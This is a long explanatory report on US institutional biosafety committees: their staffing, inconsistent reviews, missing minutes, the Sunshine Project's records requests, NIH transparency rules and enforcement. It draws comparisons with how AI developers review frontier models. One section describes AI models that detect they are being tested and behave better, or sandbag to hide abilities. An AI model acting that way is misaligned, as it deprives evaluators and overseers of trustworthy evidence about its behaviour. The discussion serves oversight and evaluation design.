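The committees in the surveys expedited reviews of work that the Guidelines reserved for the full committee. A virologist reviewing such a project alone might assess the virus well but miss a problem with the animals or the waste. The rules do allow some expedited review, since minor amendments can often skip the full meeting, and NIH's draft replacement for the Guidelines would allow some delegated review.

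A lack of staff may be part of the explanation. *The Evolving Landscape of Institutional Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs* (Johnson and Dobos, 2019) reports a national survey that compared IBCs with the committees that review animal research and research on human subjects. The survey found that 57 percent of institutions had at least one full-time employee supporting the IBC, compared with 86 percent for animal committees and 85 percent for human-subjects boards.

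Workload could explain some of this gap, since a university may have far more studies on people than on engineered microbes. But most respondents said their IBC also reviewed biological hazards beyond those NIH requires, so these committees weren't short of work. Many could get help from the institution's biosafety program, which had a full-time employee at 83 percent of institutions. At most institutions, though, the biosafety officers reported to a different administrative unit from the IBC.

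Gillum and Vogel (2022) explain why these posts are hard to fill. Federal grants don't let researchers budget for biosafety personnel, so institutions must find the money elsewhere, and the jobs often have low pay and high turnover. Gillum and Vogel warn that a shortage of biosafety staff could leave committees with insufficient or incorrect information. A committee of busy professors would have trouble noticing, because it relies on the same staff to point out what is missing.

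Opinions differ on how common weak committees are. Richard Ebright called IBC oversight "a very uneven system", though he said his own committee at Rutgers worked well. Barbara Johnson, the biosafety consultant, told Undark that weak programs were rare in her experience, but the most careless institutions probably don't hire consultants. *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure*, a white paper from April 2026, is closer to Ebright's view. It draws on national surveys, interviews and workshops, and concludes that practice is uneven and depends heavily on an institution's resources and expertise. ABSA International wants NIH's new policy to make IBC administration and biosafety work more professional. Its members would benefit from that, but the staffing figures support its case.

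### Whether two committees would decide alike

If one university's IBC would approve an experiment that another's would refuse, public safety depends partly on where the investigator works. Nobody seems to have given the same protocols to different IBCs to see whether their decisions differ. The closest evidence comes from institutional animal care and use committees, which review animal experiments at US institutions.

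Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, took a random sample of 50 of these committees. Each submitted three protocols on animal behavior that it had recently reviewed, and another committee in the sample reviewed them again. The two committees reached different decisions on 118 of the 150 protocols (79 percent), and the two sets of decisions were statistically unrelated.

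This disagreement rate is higher than the 50 percent expected from two coin tosses because the two groups differed greatly in strictness. Rice (2011), in *The institutional review board is an impediment to human research*, writes that the home committees had approved almost all of the protocols, while the outside committees approved only a small percentage. If home committees approved 98 percent of protocols and outside committees independently approved 20 percent, they would agree on (0.98 × 0.20) + (0.02 × 0.80), or about 21 percent, and disagree on the other 79 percent.

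The study is therefore better evidence that home and outside committees differ in strictness than that their decisions are random. When home committees refuse almost nothing, there are too few refusals to show whether outsiders would refuse the same projects. Rice concludes that the committees favored their own researchers. That is plausible, but a home committee may also know the laboratory and have settled some concerns in conversation, and an outside committee in a study faces no consequences for refusing a project.

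Plous and Herzog report that the outside reviewers judged 61 percent of the protocols to have at least one serious fault. These protocols were hard to understand, had a poor design, or didn't convincingly justify the type and number of animals. Some of these faults may have been outside the home committee's job. *How animal ethics committees make decisions*, a review of the research on such committees, notes that the United States does not require them to assess an experiment's scientific validity.

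The plan for the study, listed in the grants database Grantome, also called for about 500 committee members to rate the proposals individually on points such as scientific merit. Varga (2013) reports in *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* that the evaluations differed significantly on every point except the pain that the animals would probably feel, which was the only point for which the reviewers had detailed criteria.

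Varga also describes an earlier test by the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser, who in 1989 gave four invented protocols to 32 committees. The committees mostly agreed that the experiments needed changes to reduce pain and distress, but agreed less on how to assess whether using the animals was justified. In both studies, committees came closest to agreement on the harm to the animals and had more trouble judging the value of the work.

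This is only indirect evidence about IBCs, which protect people and the environment and have more detailed rules than the animal committees. NIH's risk groups and biosafety levels resemble the criteria that helped reviewers agree about pain, so two IBCs would probably agree fairly often on the containment for a familiar virus. Dual-use reviewers, however, have to weigh an experiment's value against its possible misuse, which is closer to the judgment on which the animal committees disagreed.

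Human-subjects boards, on which NIH modeled the IBCs, also differ from one another. Rice cites a study of cancer care that went to boards at 65 institutions after boards at Harvard and RAND had approved it. Boards at 20 of the institutions required changes to the protocol, and boards at 35 required changes to the consent form. Personalities may account for some of the variation between committees. *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions* (Hansen, Goodman and Chandna, 2012) summarizes earlier research which found that personal and political relations among members strongly influenced animal committees' decisions. One of the three authors worked for the animal rights group PETA, but the finding came from other researchers.

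### Why approval rates prove little

Good data on how often IBCs refuse or change projects are scarce. In GAO's 1987 survey, nearly all chairs said refusals were rare, but this was their impression, not a count of decisions. There doesn't seem to be a recent national count.

Even an exact count would be hard to interpret. Suppose three committees each receive 100 protocols, five of them unsafe. At the first, the biosafety officer gets the five fixed before the meeting, and the committee approves all 100. The second approves all 100 without reading them. The third approves the five unsafe protocols and refuses five safe ones because the paperwork is untidy. The first two committees have the same approval rate, and the third looks strictest even though it stopped none of the unsafe work.

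Data on the changes committees require are a little more informative. Researchers who read the minutes of Swedish animal ethics committees from 1989 to 2000 found that the committees had approved the great majority of applications, but 18.1 percent only after modifications. Most of the modifications they examined refined the procedures, for example by making them less painful. Some concerned projects that a committee had already approved and was reviewing for renewal, which suggests that the members were still thinking about them. Varga reports that critics took high approval rates as a sign of failure, while others replied that there is no standard for how many proposals a good committee should reject.

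But a committee can also demand changes that don't improve safety. Rice cites a trial of a Parkinson's disease treatment in which 76 percent of the changes that local boards made to the consent form only inserted the institution's standard wording. The process cost more than $100,000.

A better test would be to send committees realistic protocols with known flaws and count how many flaws they catch. This test would not require waiting for accidents, which are too rare at most institutions to show whether their committee is any good. Dresser's study came close to doing this. AI companies could test their reviewers the same way, with a risk assessment that contains a deliberate flaw.

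### What an AI assessment would contain

AI developers have no equivalent of NIH's risk groups, so reviewers must rely more on their own assessment of the risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives define what counts as safe enough. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports the arguments. The scope sets out the conditions under which the case holds, such as who can use the model and with which safeguards. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the case shows otherwise.

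Their illustrative example sets the limit at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument is that the model isn't capable enough to cause such harm, and the evidence includes capability tests and a report from outside testers. The example allows a margin for one year of expected improvement from better prompting and software, and for additional training that uses over 10 percent of the pretraining computation. Once improvements exceed these margins, the developer has to write a new case. An IBC sets a similar condition when it requires a laboratory to return for review if the experiment changes.

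Nobody can observe a one-in-ten-million risk directly, so reviewers would have to rely on a long argument in which one bad assumption could make the final number meaningless. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics in other industries say safety cases create false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners think they do. Still, when an argument is explicit, reviewers can challenge each step.

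### How published frameworks scored

The safety frameworks that AI companies had published by 2025 mostly fell well short of this. In their December 2025 assessment, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A framework got 0 percent on a criterion it didn't mention, 50 percent for a reasonably structured approach with important gaps, and 100 percent for an exemplary approach. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher scored each criterion, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency. The criteria fall into four groups that count equally toward the overall score.

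| Framework | Overall | Governance | Reducing risks | Analyzing risks | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
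| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

The last row shows what a company would score if it copied the strongest commitment that any of the 12 had made on each point. That score is 54 percent, three times the median, so companies could have improved a lot by adopting one another's commitments. The exception is risk analysis, where the combined score is only 39 percent.

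Risk analysis is also where a reviewer most needs help. No company scored above 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A company reviewer who thinks a risk is unacceptable may have only an opinion to set against the product team's, whereas an IBC member who thinks a laboratory's containment is too weak can cite the requirements for its biosafety level. The companies also scored between 0 and 10 percent on looking for kinds of risk not yet identified.

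These scores are for documents, and what companies do could be better or worse than what they wrote. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Rankings also depend on what the raters count. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, a project that looked at a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI, where they did the work, had helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24 percent.

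The benchmark was deliberately demanding, so a score of 34 percent doesn't mean that Anthropic managed a third of its risks. The score is also for version 2.2 of the company's policy, which is no longer in force. The ratings are best read as a baseline for late 2025.

### When testers run out of time

A good framework doesn't help much if testers have too little time to apply it. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

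The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (April 2025) that some testers were getting only days with new models, compared with months for GPT-4 before its release in 2023. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. OpenAI said automated tests and other improvements had made its evaluations more efficient.

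Both could be true, because automation can repeat known tests much faster but is less likely to speed up the discovery of a danger that nobody has written a test for. A biologist normally can't start work until the IBC approves it, whereas at OpenAI, by these accounts, the launch date determined how long the assessment could take.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic held back its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it judged the model to be far better at hacking than earlier models. The company gave access only to selected organizations through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

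An IBC would recognize this restricted release as approval with conditions. Refusing all use would have denied defenders a powerful tool, and a general release would have given it to attackers at the same time as defenders. But the restriction addressed misuse by customers and came after Anthropic had trained the model, so it isn't evidence that review can stop a training run.

On June 9, about two months after the restricted release, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. The company now restricted what people could use such a model for instead of who could use it, much as an IBC might lift a restriction once a laboratory installs better equipment.

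### Models that recognize a test

An AI model may work out from the wording or setting of a task that it is probably being tested, and then behave better than it would in real use. It might also deliberately do badly to hide an ability, which evaluators call sandbagging. Biosafety committees don't have this problem, because a virus doesn't behave differently when someone studies it, although results in ferrets may still mislead researchers about humans. Stelling and colleagues give such behavior by models as one reason AI developers may need to act earlier against risks than older industries did.

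A good test result is harder to interpret if the model can tell when it is being tested. A new model that breaks out of its test environment far less often than its predecessor may be better behaved, or it may only be better at noticing tests, and the results alone aren't enough to tell which.

Reviewers could lose much of their evidence if a model suspects it is being tested. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent test scenarios, reviewers can be about 95 percent confident that it would misbehave in fewer than 0.3 percent of similar ones. But suppose its written reasoning mentions in 960 of them that this might be a test, and reviewers trust only the other 40. They can then be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 7 percent. Discarding the 960 may be too strict, since the model might have behaved well anyway, but even the other 40 may be unreliable, because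 a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

Developers can make tests look more like ordinary work, or check whether a model behaves worse when it shows no sign of suspecting a test. They can also start with a small, closely monitored internal deployment and expand it only if the model's behavior matches the test results. An IBC that isn't sure how an altered virus will grow can likewise approve a small culture first and review the results before the laboratory makes more.

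## Keeping a record that outsiders can read

Under the NIH Guidelines, institutions must give the minutes of their IBC meetings to anyone who asks. NIH also encourages institutions to let the public attend when possible, provided this doesn't compromise privacy or trade secrets. For decades NIH did not collect the minutes itself, so a committee that never met could stay on NIH's register for years unless an outsider asked for them.

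### The Sunshine Project's faxes

In January 2004 Edward Hammond, director of the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, began faxing IBCs across the country to ask for the minutes of their last two meetings. He was looking for information about weapons research, not for flaws in biosafety oversight. *Biosafety Committees Come Under Scrutiny* (Field, 2005) put the number of recipients at nearly 400, and Undark later gave 390. *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds*, an article in the UCSD Guardian, a student newspaper, gave 439. The first two accounts are fuller and agree, so about 390 is the safer figure.

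Biosafety officers and university lawyers debated on their mailing lists whether to answer. One officer vowed to respond "when and only when directed by the NIH to do so." Field reported that 82 percent of public universities and 79 percent of private ones replied, compared with 45 percent of biotechnology companies. But only two-thirds of the public universities and 57 percent of the private ones produced minutes showing that the committee had reviewed a protocol.

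Hammond's report, *Mandate for Failure*, rated fewer than 5 percent of the committees "adequate" in the public oversight they allowed. Hammond set that standard himself and favored tougher rules, so the individual cases are more informative than the rating, especially since Field asked the universities about several of them.

Tulane had no minutes to send because its committee had worked by telephone and e-mail until 2004. The Medical College of Wisconsin said its committee had reviewed 222 protocols in three and a half years, but its only records of this were approval letters. Rockefeller University counted 161 protocols in four and a half years but had only one set of minutes. At the University of Hawaii, the biosafety officer sent minutes of two meetings and later acknowledged that he had written them from memory for the Sunshine Project.

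Tulane, Wisconsin and Rockefeller may have reviewed every protocol carefully, but an approval letter records only the decision. When protocols are reviewed by e-mail, a member who has doubts may also never learn that a colleague shares them. NIH held that a committee had to convene. Tulane and Rockefeller told Field that their committees had since begun meeting in person, and Wisconsin planned its first face-to-face meeting for May 2005.

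Other committees had done little review to record. In *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond*, Hammond (2007) told a House subcommittee that the University of Georgia had no minutes on experiments with major genes of the 1918 pandemic flu because its committee had never reviewed them. At North Carolina State University, the outgoing chair wrote that he had approved the previous year's protocols alone. The University of South Carolina could show only two committee meetings. Members discussed Hammond's three requests for their minutes at the first, in July 2004, and discussed the same requests at the second, fourteen months later.

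NIH responded with guidance on May 14, 2004, eleven days after Hammond first asked the agency to suspend payments to nine institutions. Amy Patterson, who directed the NIH office responsible for IBCs, explained the rule to committees in *Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings* (Patterson, 2004). She wrote that minutes should cover the main points of discussion and the reasons for particular decisions, but needn't attribute remarks to individuals. Institutions could black out trade secrets, home addresses and details that would compromise security. Washington University in St. Louis had offered to let Hammond read its minutes on site, but Patterson considered it generally inappropriate to make people travel. She also made clear that "the public" meant everyone, wherever they lived.

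### Matching the minutes to the grants

In 2006 Hammond tried again with a better method. The Sunshine Project (2006) set out to survey all 444 committees then registered with NIH, this time asking for three years of minutes. Hammond and Margaret Race, an ecologist at the SETI Institute, chose 100 institutions with laboratories at BSL-3 or above and compared their minutes with public databases of federal grants. If a grant appeared to need BSL-3 containment, the minutes should have included a review of the project.

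| Relevant grants that the minutes covered | Institutions | Share of the 68 with such grants |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 3% |
| Most | 11 | 16% |
| Less than half | 28 | 41% |
| None | 27 | 40% |
| No relevant grant found | 32 | |

The mismatch has several possible causes. Some committees may never have seen the project. Others may have had no duty to review it, because it involved no recombinant DNA and a third of these committees reviewed only recombinant DNA work. Many minutes were also too vague to match to any project, since only 27 percent of the institutions routinely named the organisms, although NIH had told them to. The survey is therefore better evidence of bad records than of missing reviews. But with bad records, people who live near a BSL-3 laboratory still can't tell whether a project was reviewed, which NIH wanted the minutes to show.

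In February 2008, Race presented survey data from hundreds of institutions in a talk at CISAC, Stanford University's center for international security. CISAC's *Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2008), which announced the talk, describes "serious ongoing problems" with compliance and an immediate need to improve or replace the system. Race and Hammond published an evaluation the same year.

Good minutes let an outsider catch a mistake that the committee and NIH both missed. Hammond learned from the minutes that researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had worked with complete genetic copies of the Ebola virus at BSL-3 in 2005 and 2006. By his reading, the Guidelines required BSL-4, because nobody had irreversibly disabled the copies. The university's IBC had approved the work, and NIH had funded it.

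Outsiders could learn from missing minutes too. In July 2004 Hammond complained to NIH about the Institute for Genomic Research in Maryland, which typically had about 150 active projects but whose committee had met only twice. When NIH inquired, the institute found nine projects that its committee should have reviewed but hadn't. Some involved potential biological weapons, including the bacterium that causes plague. The committee reviewed them in January 2005, but as of July 2006 it had no minutes of any later meeting.

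Minutes are reliable only if the person who writes them is honest. The biotechnology company AlphaVax kept a memo stating that its committee "met and reviewed" an amendment on July 12, 2006, and nothing in the memo would have led a reader to doubt it. The company conceded that the committee had not met since May 2003. Instead, the company had been e-mailing safety documents to the members and then writing a memo to approve the work.

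Companies could also respond to requests by withdrawing their committees from NIH's register. In November 2006 Hammond filed complaints against 40 private-sector committees that had not honored his requests. By the following September, eight companies had provided at least some minutes, while about twice as many, 17, had withdrawn their committees and provided none. Five said they had never received the requests, one said it had suspended its research, and NIH had not yet replied about the other nine. NIH could do little about withdrawals by companies it wasn't funding.

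Hammond found that five of the 20 largest independent US biotechnology companies had registered committees and two disclosed their minutes. Both were based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, whose ordinance made the NIH rules compulsory.

### Eight institutions in New York

Undark repeated the test on a small scale in October 2021. Its reporter asked eight institutions in the New York area for recent minutes and permission to attend a meeting. None had supplied minutes after six weeks and repeated reminders. SUNY Downstate never replied, and the message to the Albert Einstein College of Medicine bounced because the committee's public address accepted mail only from insiders and approved senders.

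Four eventually did and invited the reporter to a meeting. A fifth, Weill Cornell Medicine, had its minutes ready after nearly five months. NYU Langone's committee met entirely online, but the reporter had to watch from a conference room in Manhattan with a press officer, a biosafety administrator and someone from the legal office. A spokesperson said any member of the public would have to do the same.

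One of the four, New York Medical College (2021), dated its policy on public requests for minutes December 16, 2021, about two months after Undark wrote. The college may already have been planning the policy, but it replaced no earlier one, so the committee had evidently been working without a written procedure for a duty that NIH had spelled out 17 years before.

Eight institutions in one city are too few to represent the country, and Georgia State, Vanderbilt and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill answered Undark faster. The three meetings the reporter watched had brisk discussions of a wide range of research. A committee that is slow to share its minutes may still be reviewing well. This gives outsiders another reason to want the minutes, since they can't otherwise tell a good committee from an idle one.

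### The case for secrecy

Institutions have some good reasons to be careful about what they disclose. Activists oppose some recombinant DNA research, and virologists and other scientists reported harassment and threats during the COVID-19 pandemic. A thief could use a laboratory's location, and a protocol may contain a company's trade secrets. Rebecca Moritz, then the biosafety director at Colorado State University, told Undark that she was "all for transparency" as long as it didn't endanger intellectual property, security or a researcher's personal safety. She added that some institutions would prefer nobody knew what they were doing.

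Most of these concerns justify blacking out a few details, not withholding whole documents. By 2007 Hammond had filed more than 1,000 requests for laboratory records. In his experience, removing room numbers and descriptions of security systems was enough to address the security concerns, and many records contained no such information. Blacking out details is less effective against harassment, because the sensitive detail is often the researcher's name. The Medical College of Georgia at first left protocol reviews out of its minutes to protect researchers' anonymity, and later replaced their names with numbers.

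Boston University, by contrast, was voluntarily posting all its IBC minutes online by 2022. "We have no secrets," Kate Mellouk, who oversaw research compliance there, told Undark. The university's high-containment laboratory, where scientists study Ebola and other pathogens, had met strong local opposition after it won a federal grant in 2003, and the university responded by committing to full transparency.

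A university with a BSL-4 laboratory and determined opponents has about as much reason for secrecy as any, so its decision to publish its biosafety committee's minutes weakens the argument that publication is too dangerous for other institutions. Publication didn't prevent a public dispute over the university's hybrid coronavirus later that year, but the committee had no duty to discuss dual-use risks, and minutes can only record what a committee discusses.

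### From minutes on request to minutes online

Some institutions were still not answering requests for minutes in 2025. That February, Hammond complained to NIH that the University of Southern California had ignored his request while it planned experiments with H5N1 bird flu, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet.

On March 28, 2025, NIH announced that institutions would have to post their biosafety committees' minutes. The notice's title, as given in University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025), includes the phrase "Maximal Transparency". For meetings since June 1, 2025, institutions must post minutes as soon as the committee approves them and keep them online for at least five years, according to NIH's *FAQs About IBC Meetings and Minutes*. Minutes of older meetings remain available on request.

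NIH also barred institutions from blacking out information that is widely available elsewhere, such as the names of committee members and principal investigators, the agents in use, or the grant numbers. Minutes must name the investigator and the project, cite the applicable section of the Guidelines, give the biosafety level, and confirm that the staff have suitable training. A reader can use these details to check a committee's decision against the rule it was supposed to apply, as Hammond did with the Ebola work.

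Wadsworth Center's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) are a fairly typical example. Eight members of the committee at Wadsworth, New York State's public health laboratory, met by video on May 11, 2026, and three were absent. They had no new applications but considered a change to a tuberculosis project. The minutes cite the section of the Guidelines on putting recombinant DNA into Risk Group 3 organisms, so anyone who knows the Guidelines can look up what that section requires.

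With minutes online, a researcher could repeat Race and Hammond's comparison without writing to 444 committees. But the public still learns of a decision only after it is made. At Rosalind Franklin University (2025), the committee approved its August minutes on September 9, so a laboratory approved in August could have been working for four weeks before any neighbor read about it. Neighbors could find out sooner by attending the meeting, but according to the September minutes, nobody had asked to attend.

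Even full minutes leave a lot out. They don't cover projects that nobody submitted, and they may not include problems that the biosafety officer fixed before the meeting. They can also leave out dissent, because they have to record whether a motion passed but needn't name who objected. A reader who sees "approved" after every item can't tell whether the members were satisfied or had stopped paying attention, unless the minutes also record the members' reasons.

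### The draft policy of August 2026

On August 19, 2026, NIH proposed a biosafety policy that would replace the NIH Guidelines and require every institution to use NIH's templates for minutes and incident reports. Committees currently choose their own format, so one may write a page about a protocol while another lists only its title. A template would make minutes easier to compare, though it could also encourage members to do no more than fill in the boxes.

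Each institution would keep a current list of its committee members on its website instead of sending NIH an annual roster. It would also post its incident reports, including reports of minor incidents that it doesn't have to send to NIH, such as a laboratory mouse bite at BSL-2. At present, people have to obtain reports through the Freedom of Information Act, according to NIH's summary of changes (2026).

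The draft would widen the policy's scope to unmodified organisms that cause human disease and to toxins. This would remove one of the ambiguities in Race and Hammond's survey, because a committee could no longer leave out a dangerous pathogen on the grounds that nobody had altered its DNA.

The draft would also let one member or a small group approve certain lower-risk work on behalf of the full committee, which the Guidelines don't allow. This includes work with unmodified organisms in the second risk group, modified organisms in the first, well-characterized cell lines, and toxins that aren't on the federal list of the most dangerous ones. The change makes sense if it leaves members more time for the hard cases. But a decision that one person makes outside a meeting could leave a record as thin as Wisconsin's approval letters, so the change's value to outsiders will depend on whether institutions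 publish those decisions and the reasons for them.

The policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version, according to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026). Comments closed on October 19, 2026, so committees will work under the existing Guidelines until at least spring 2027.

### What AI developers publish

AI developers publish far more pages about each model than an IBC does about each experiment, but the two cover different things. The developers' main documents are model cards (also called system cards) and, at Anthropic, Risk Reports.

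An IBC's minutes might cover an experiment in half a page, but they record who attended, what the committee approved and under which rule. A system card usually presents the company's case for a decision it has already made. Readers can learn how a model did on a hacking test without finding out whether a reviewer objected, how long the reviewers had to read the results, or whether they changed anything.

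Developers sometimes release a model without a model card, as xAI did with Grok 4. A card published with a product also can't cover training runs that the company abandoned or models that only its staff use, which leaves out much of what an internal committee might refuse.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, computing power, models and how people use them. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had changed some criteria and added companies, so the fall doesn't mean that the same developers became that much more secretive. The index is mostly about the models, so a developer could score well without revealing anything about how its safety committee reaches decisions.

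Outsiders have learned about actual decisions mainly from litigation and former employees. Zico Kolter's account of the delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested and Mira Murati's account of a bypassed safety board both came out in a lawsuit, and a former OpenAI employee told the public about Microsoft's early tests in India. These accounts are valuable, but they depend on who happens to sue, resign or talk to a reporter, so a routine, undisputed approval will probably never become public this way.

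OpenAI's proposed review of training runs would at least create a better record inside the company. The dissent report and the training team's reply would preserve disagreements that IBC minutes tend to leave out. That would help the board and auditors, but outsiders would still have to trust the board and auditors.

The arguments for secrecy in AI resemble those in biology and are in some respects stronger. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help someone repeat the attack, and training methods are among a developer's most valuable secrets. California's SB 53 lets companies redact such material from the documents it requires them to publish, but they generally have to describe what they removed and why. The date of a review, the number of reviewers and the fact that one objected would rarely help an attacker or a competitor.

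### Telling a real review from a formality

Suppose two developers each publish a notice that their committee has approved a training run. At the first, the reviewers got the safety case on Monday and approved it on Tuesday without questions. At the second, the reviewers had the safety case for three weeks. One reviewer doubted the monitoring, so staff planted 50 violations to test it, and the monitors missed four. The team fixed the fault and repeated the test before the committee approved the run. Both companies would still publish the same notice and have the same approval rate.

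A page or two about each decision would be enough to tell these reviews apart. Judging from what went wrong with IBC minutes, it would need to contain:

- the dates on which reviewers received the evidence, made their decision and allowed the work to begin
- the posts of the people who decided, and whether any of them had a stake in the run or stepped aside
- the rule or threshold they applied, and their reasons for thinking that the run met it
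- the most serious objection and the answer to it, without the objector's name if necessary
- any changes or conditions they required

A developer could hold back the most sensitive parts for a few months, since outsiders would use the record to judge the committee, not to intervene in a particular run. Reviewers who expect publication may write more guardedly, or settle their disagreements by telephone before writing anything down. Leaving out names should help.

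Such records would still not reveal the runs that skipped review. Race and Hammond could spot gaps in the minutes because the government had published a separate list of grants, but there is no comparable public list of AI training runs. If a developer published ten careful records, outsiders could not tell whether it had done ten large runs or thirty. They would need a count from a source other than the review committee, such as usage logs from the company's computing clusters.

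## Checking on approved work and reporting incidents

An IBC approves a plan for an experiment, but the laboratory might not follow it. Staff leave, equipment fails, and an altered virus may grow faster than anyone predicted. The NIH Guidelines therefore make the committee and its institution responsible for checking on the work after approval and reporting serious problems to NIH.

### From a needlestick to a report

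The institution's biosafety officer does much of the checking. An institution must appoint one if it does recombinant DNA research at BSL-3 or BSL-4, or grows cultures of more than 10 liters, and the officer must inspect the laboratories periodically. An inspector can notice problems that don't appear on a form, such as a broken safety cabinet or a freezer holding a virus that nobody registered. Investigators are supposed to go back to the committee when they change an experiment, and an inspector can catch those who didn't by comparing the registration with the laboratory's notebooks.

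Suppose a technician in a BSL-2 laboratory pricks a finger with a needle contaminated with an engineered virus. The technician tells the principal investigator. Because this is a clear exposure, it must be reported to the IBC and NIH immediately. The Guidelines allow 30 days for reporting other significant accidents, illnesses and violations. The committee then tries to find out why the accident happened. It might ask the laboratory to replace the needles with blunt ones, and the institution can suspend the project until the committee is satisfied.

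Incident reporting depends on technicians, who may expect to be blamed for an accident. If a technician keeps quiet, nobody further up has anything to report. An institution that files no incident reports for five years may be very careful, or its staff may have learned not to mention accidents, and NIH can't tell which from the reports alone. NIH's 2026 draft policy would have institutions post their reports online, but that would not reveal accidents that nobody reported.

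### A funder that does not audit

On paper, NIH has strong sanctions. Patterson (2004), in *Recombinant DNA Research and Institutional Biosafety Committees*, reminded all institutions with NIH funding that if they did not comply, NIH could suspend or end their funding for recombinant DNA research, or require them to get federal approval in advance for any or all of their recombinant DNA projects. Patterson sent this memo in December, several months into Edward Hammond's campaign for committee minutes, and announced that NIH would visit selected institutions in the coming year to gather information about compliance and teach them the rules.

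The emphasis on teaching fits how NIH saw the problem. According to *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005), an article reposted by GMWatch, NIH's biotechnology office said while investigating Hammond's complaints in 2005 that many universities had simply misunderstood the Guidelines, which were broadly written and open to several interpretations. Some of them probably had, but the requirement to have a committee that meets is hard to misread. Hammond told Undark that Utah State University, a center of research on biological weapons agents, had no record of its committee meeting in about ten years, if ever.

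By 2022 NIH described its role as reactive. Jessica Tucker, the acting deputy director of its Office of Science Policy, acknowledged to Undark that NIH did not audit IBCs to make sure they were functioning, because auditing "isn't really our role as a funder." Her office dealt with compliance problems as they arose and received thousands of emails a year with questions. For routine checks, institutions could evaluate their own committees with a tool that NIH issued in 2009 and revised in 2014. Although conscientious institutions could learn a lot from it, those whose committees had stopped meeting were unlikely to fill it in.

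NIH could still be tough once it knew about a problem. It made Virginia Tech's IBC review all the relevant research on campus again. This was a serious burden, since re-reviewing 200 active protocols of 75 pages each, for example, means reading 15,000 pages. But the re-review directly targeted the projects that might have been unsafe, and Zach Adelman, who later chaired the committee, remembered it as the start of real oversight there.

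Withdrawing funds would have been a cruder remedy, punishing careful laboratories along with careless ones and stopping research that NIH had chosen to support. A funder will hesitate to use a penalty that damages its own program, and institutions presumably know this, so re-review and advance approval are more believable threats. But Undark doesn't explain how NIH found out about Virginia Tech, and an agency that doesn't audit usually learns of problems through complaints.

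Critics have objected to NIH policing its own grantees since the Guidelines were first issued. At a 1976 hearing in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city councilmember David Clem objected that an agency with "a vested interest" would regulate research that it also initiated, funded and encouraged. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers biologist, calls the system "voluntary, not monitored, and not enforced." He wants binding regulations enforced by an independent federal agency. Even David Gillum, a past president of the biosafety officers' association, told Undark that many people in his field would agree that NIH perhaps shouldn't be policing itself.

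NIH responds that funding and oversight belong together. Tucker said NIH's mission was to "responsibly fund research", and that oversight was the "responsible" part. NIH has also argued that it is well placed to manage the committees because it already reviews the details of the science. It adds that IBCs are only one layer of protection.

This has some merit, because NIH knows which projects it funds and a grantee will answer its letters more quickly than a stranger's. But NIH made little use of this advantage. Margaret Race and Hammond compared committee minutes with grants using public databases, and NIH could have done the same with better data. Tucker's reason for not auditing also supports the critics. If audits aren't a funder's job, and only the funder oversees the committees, then no one is responsible for auditing them.

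### Texas A&M

In February 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University helped clean a chamber used to expose animals to airborne *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes a long, feverish illness in people. She became infected and was ill for weeks before doctors identified the cause in April. She recovered with antibiotics.

*Brucella* was a "select agent", one of the pathogens and toxins that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture regulate. The university was required to report the infection to the CDC immediately but did not. In 2006 it learned that three other workers had antibodies suggesting exposure to the bacterium that causes Q fever, another select agent, and did not report that either.

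The infection came to light because Hammond's Sunshine Project requested the university's records under the Texas public information law. In April 2007, about a year after the diagnosis and while the request was pending, the university reported the *Brucella* case to the CDC. The CDC stopped the university's *Brucella* work later that month. In June the Sunshine Project publicized the Q fever exposures, and on June 30 the CDC suspended all of the university's select agent research. CDC investigators then found other violations, including missing vials and people working with agents without authorization. In February 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million.

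The CDC's rules had the legal force that the NIH Guidelines lack, and the CDC inspected laboratories, but the infections came to light only after an outsider's request. Inspectors see a laboratory only on the day they visit, when a past illness may have left no trace in the room. Once the infections were reported, the law let the CDC stop a whole research program within about three months, and the fine gave other universities a good reason to check their own files.

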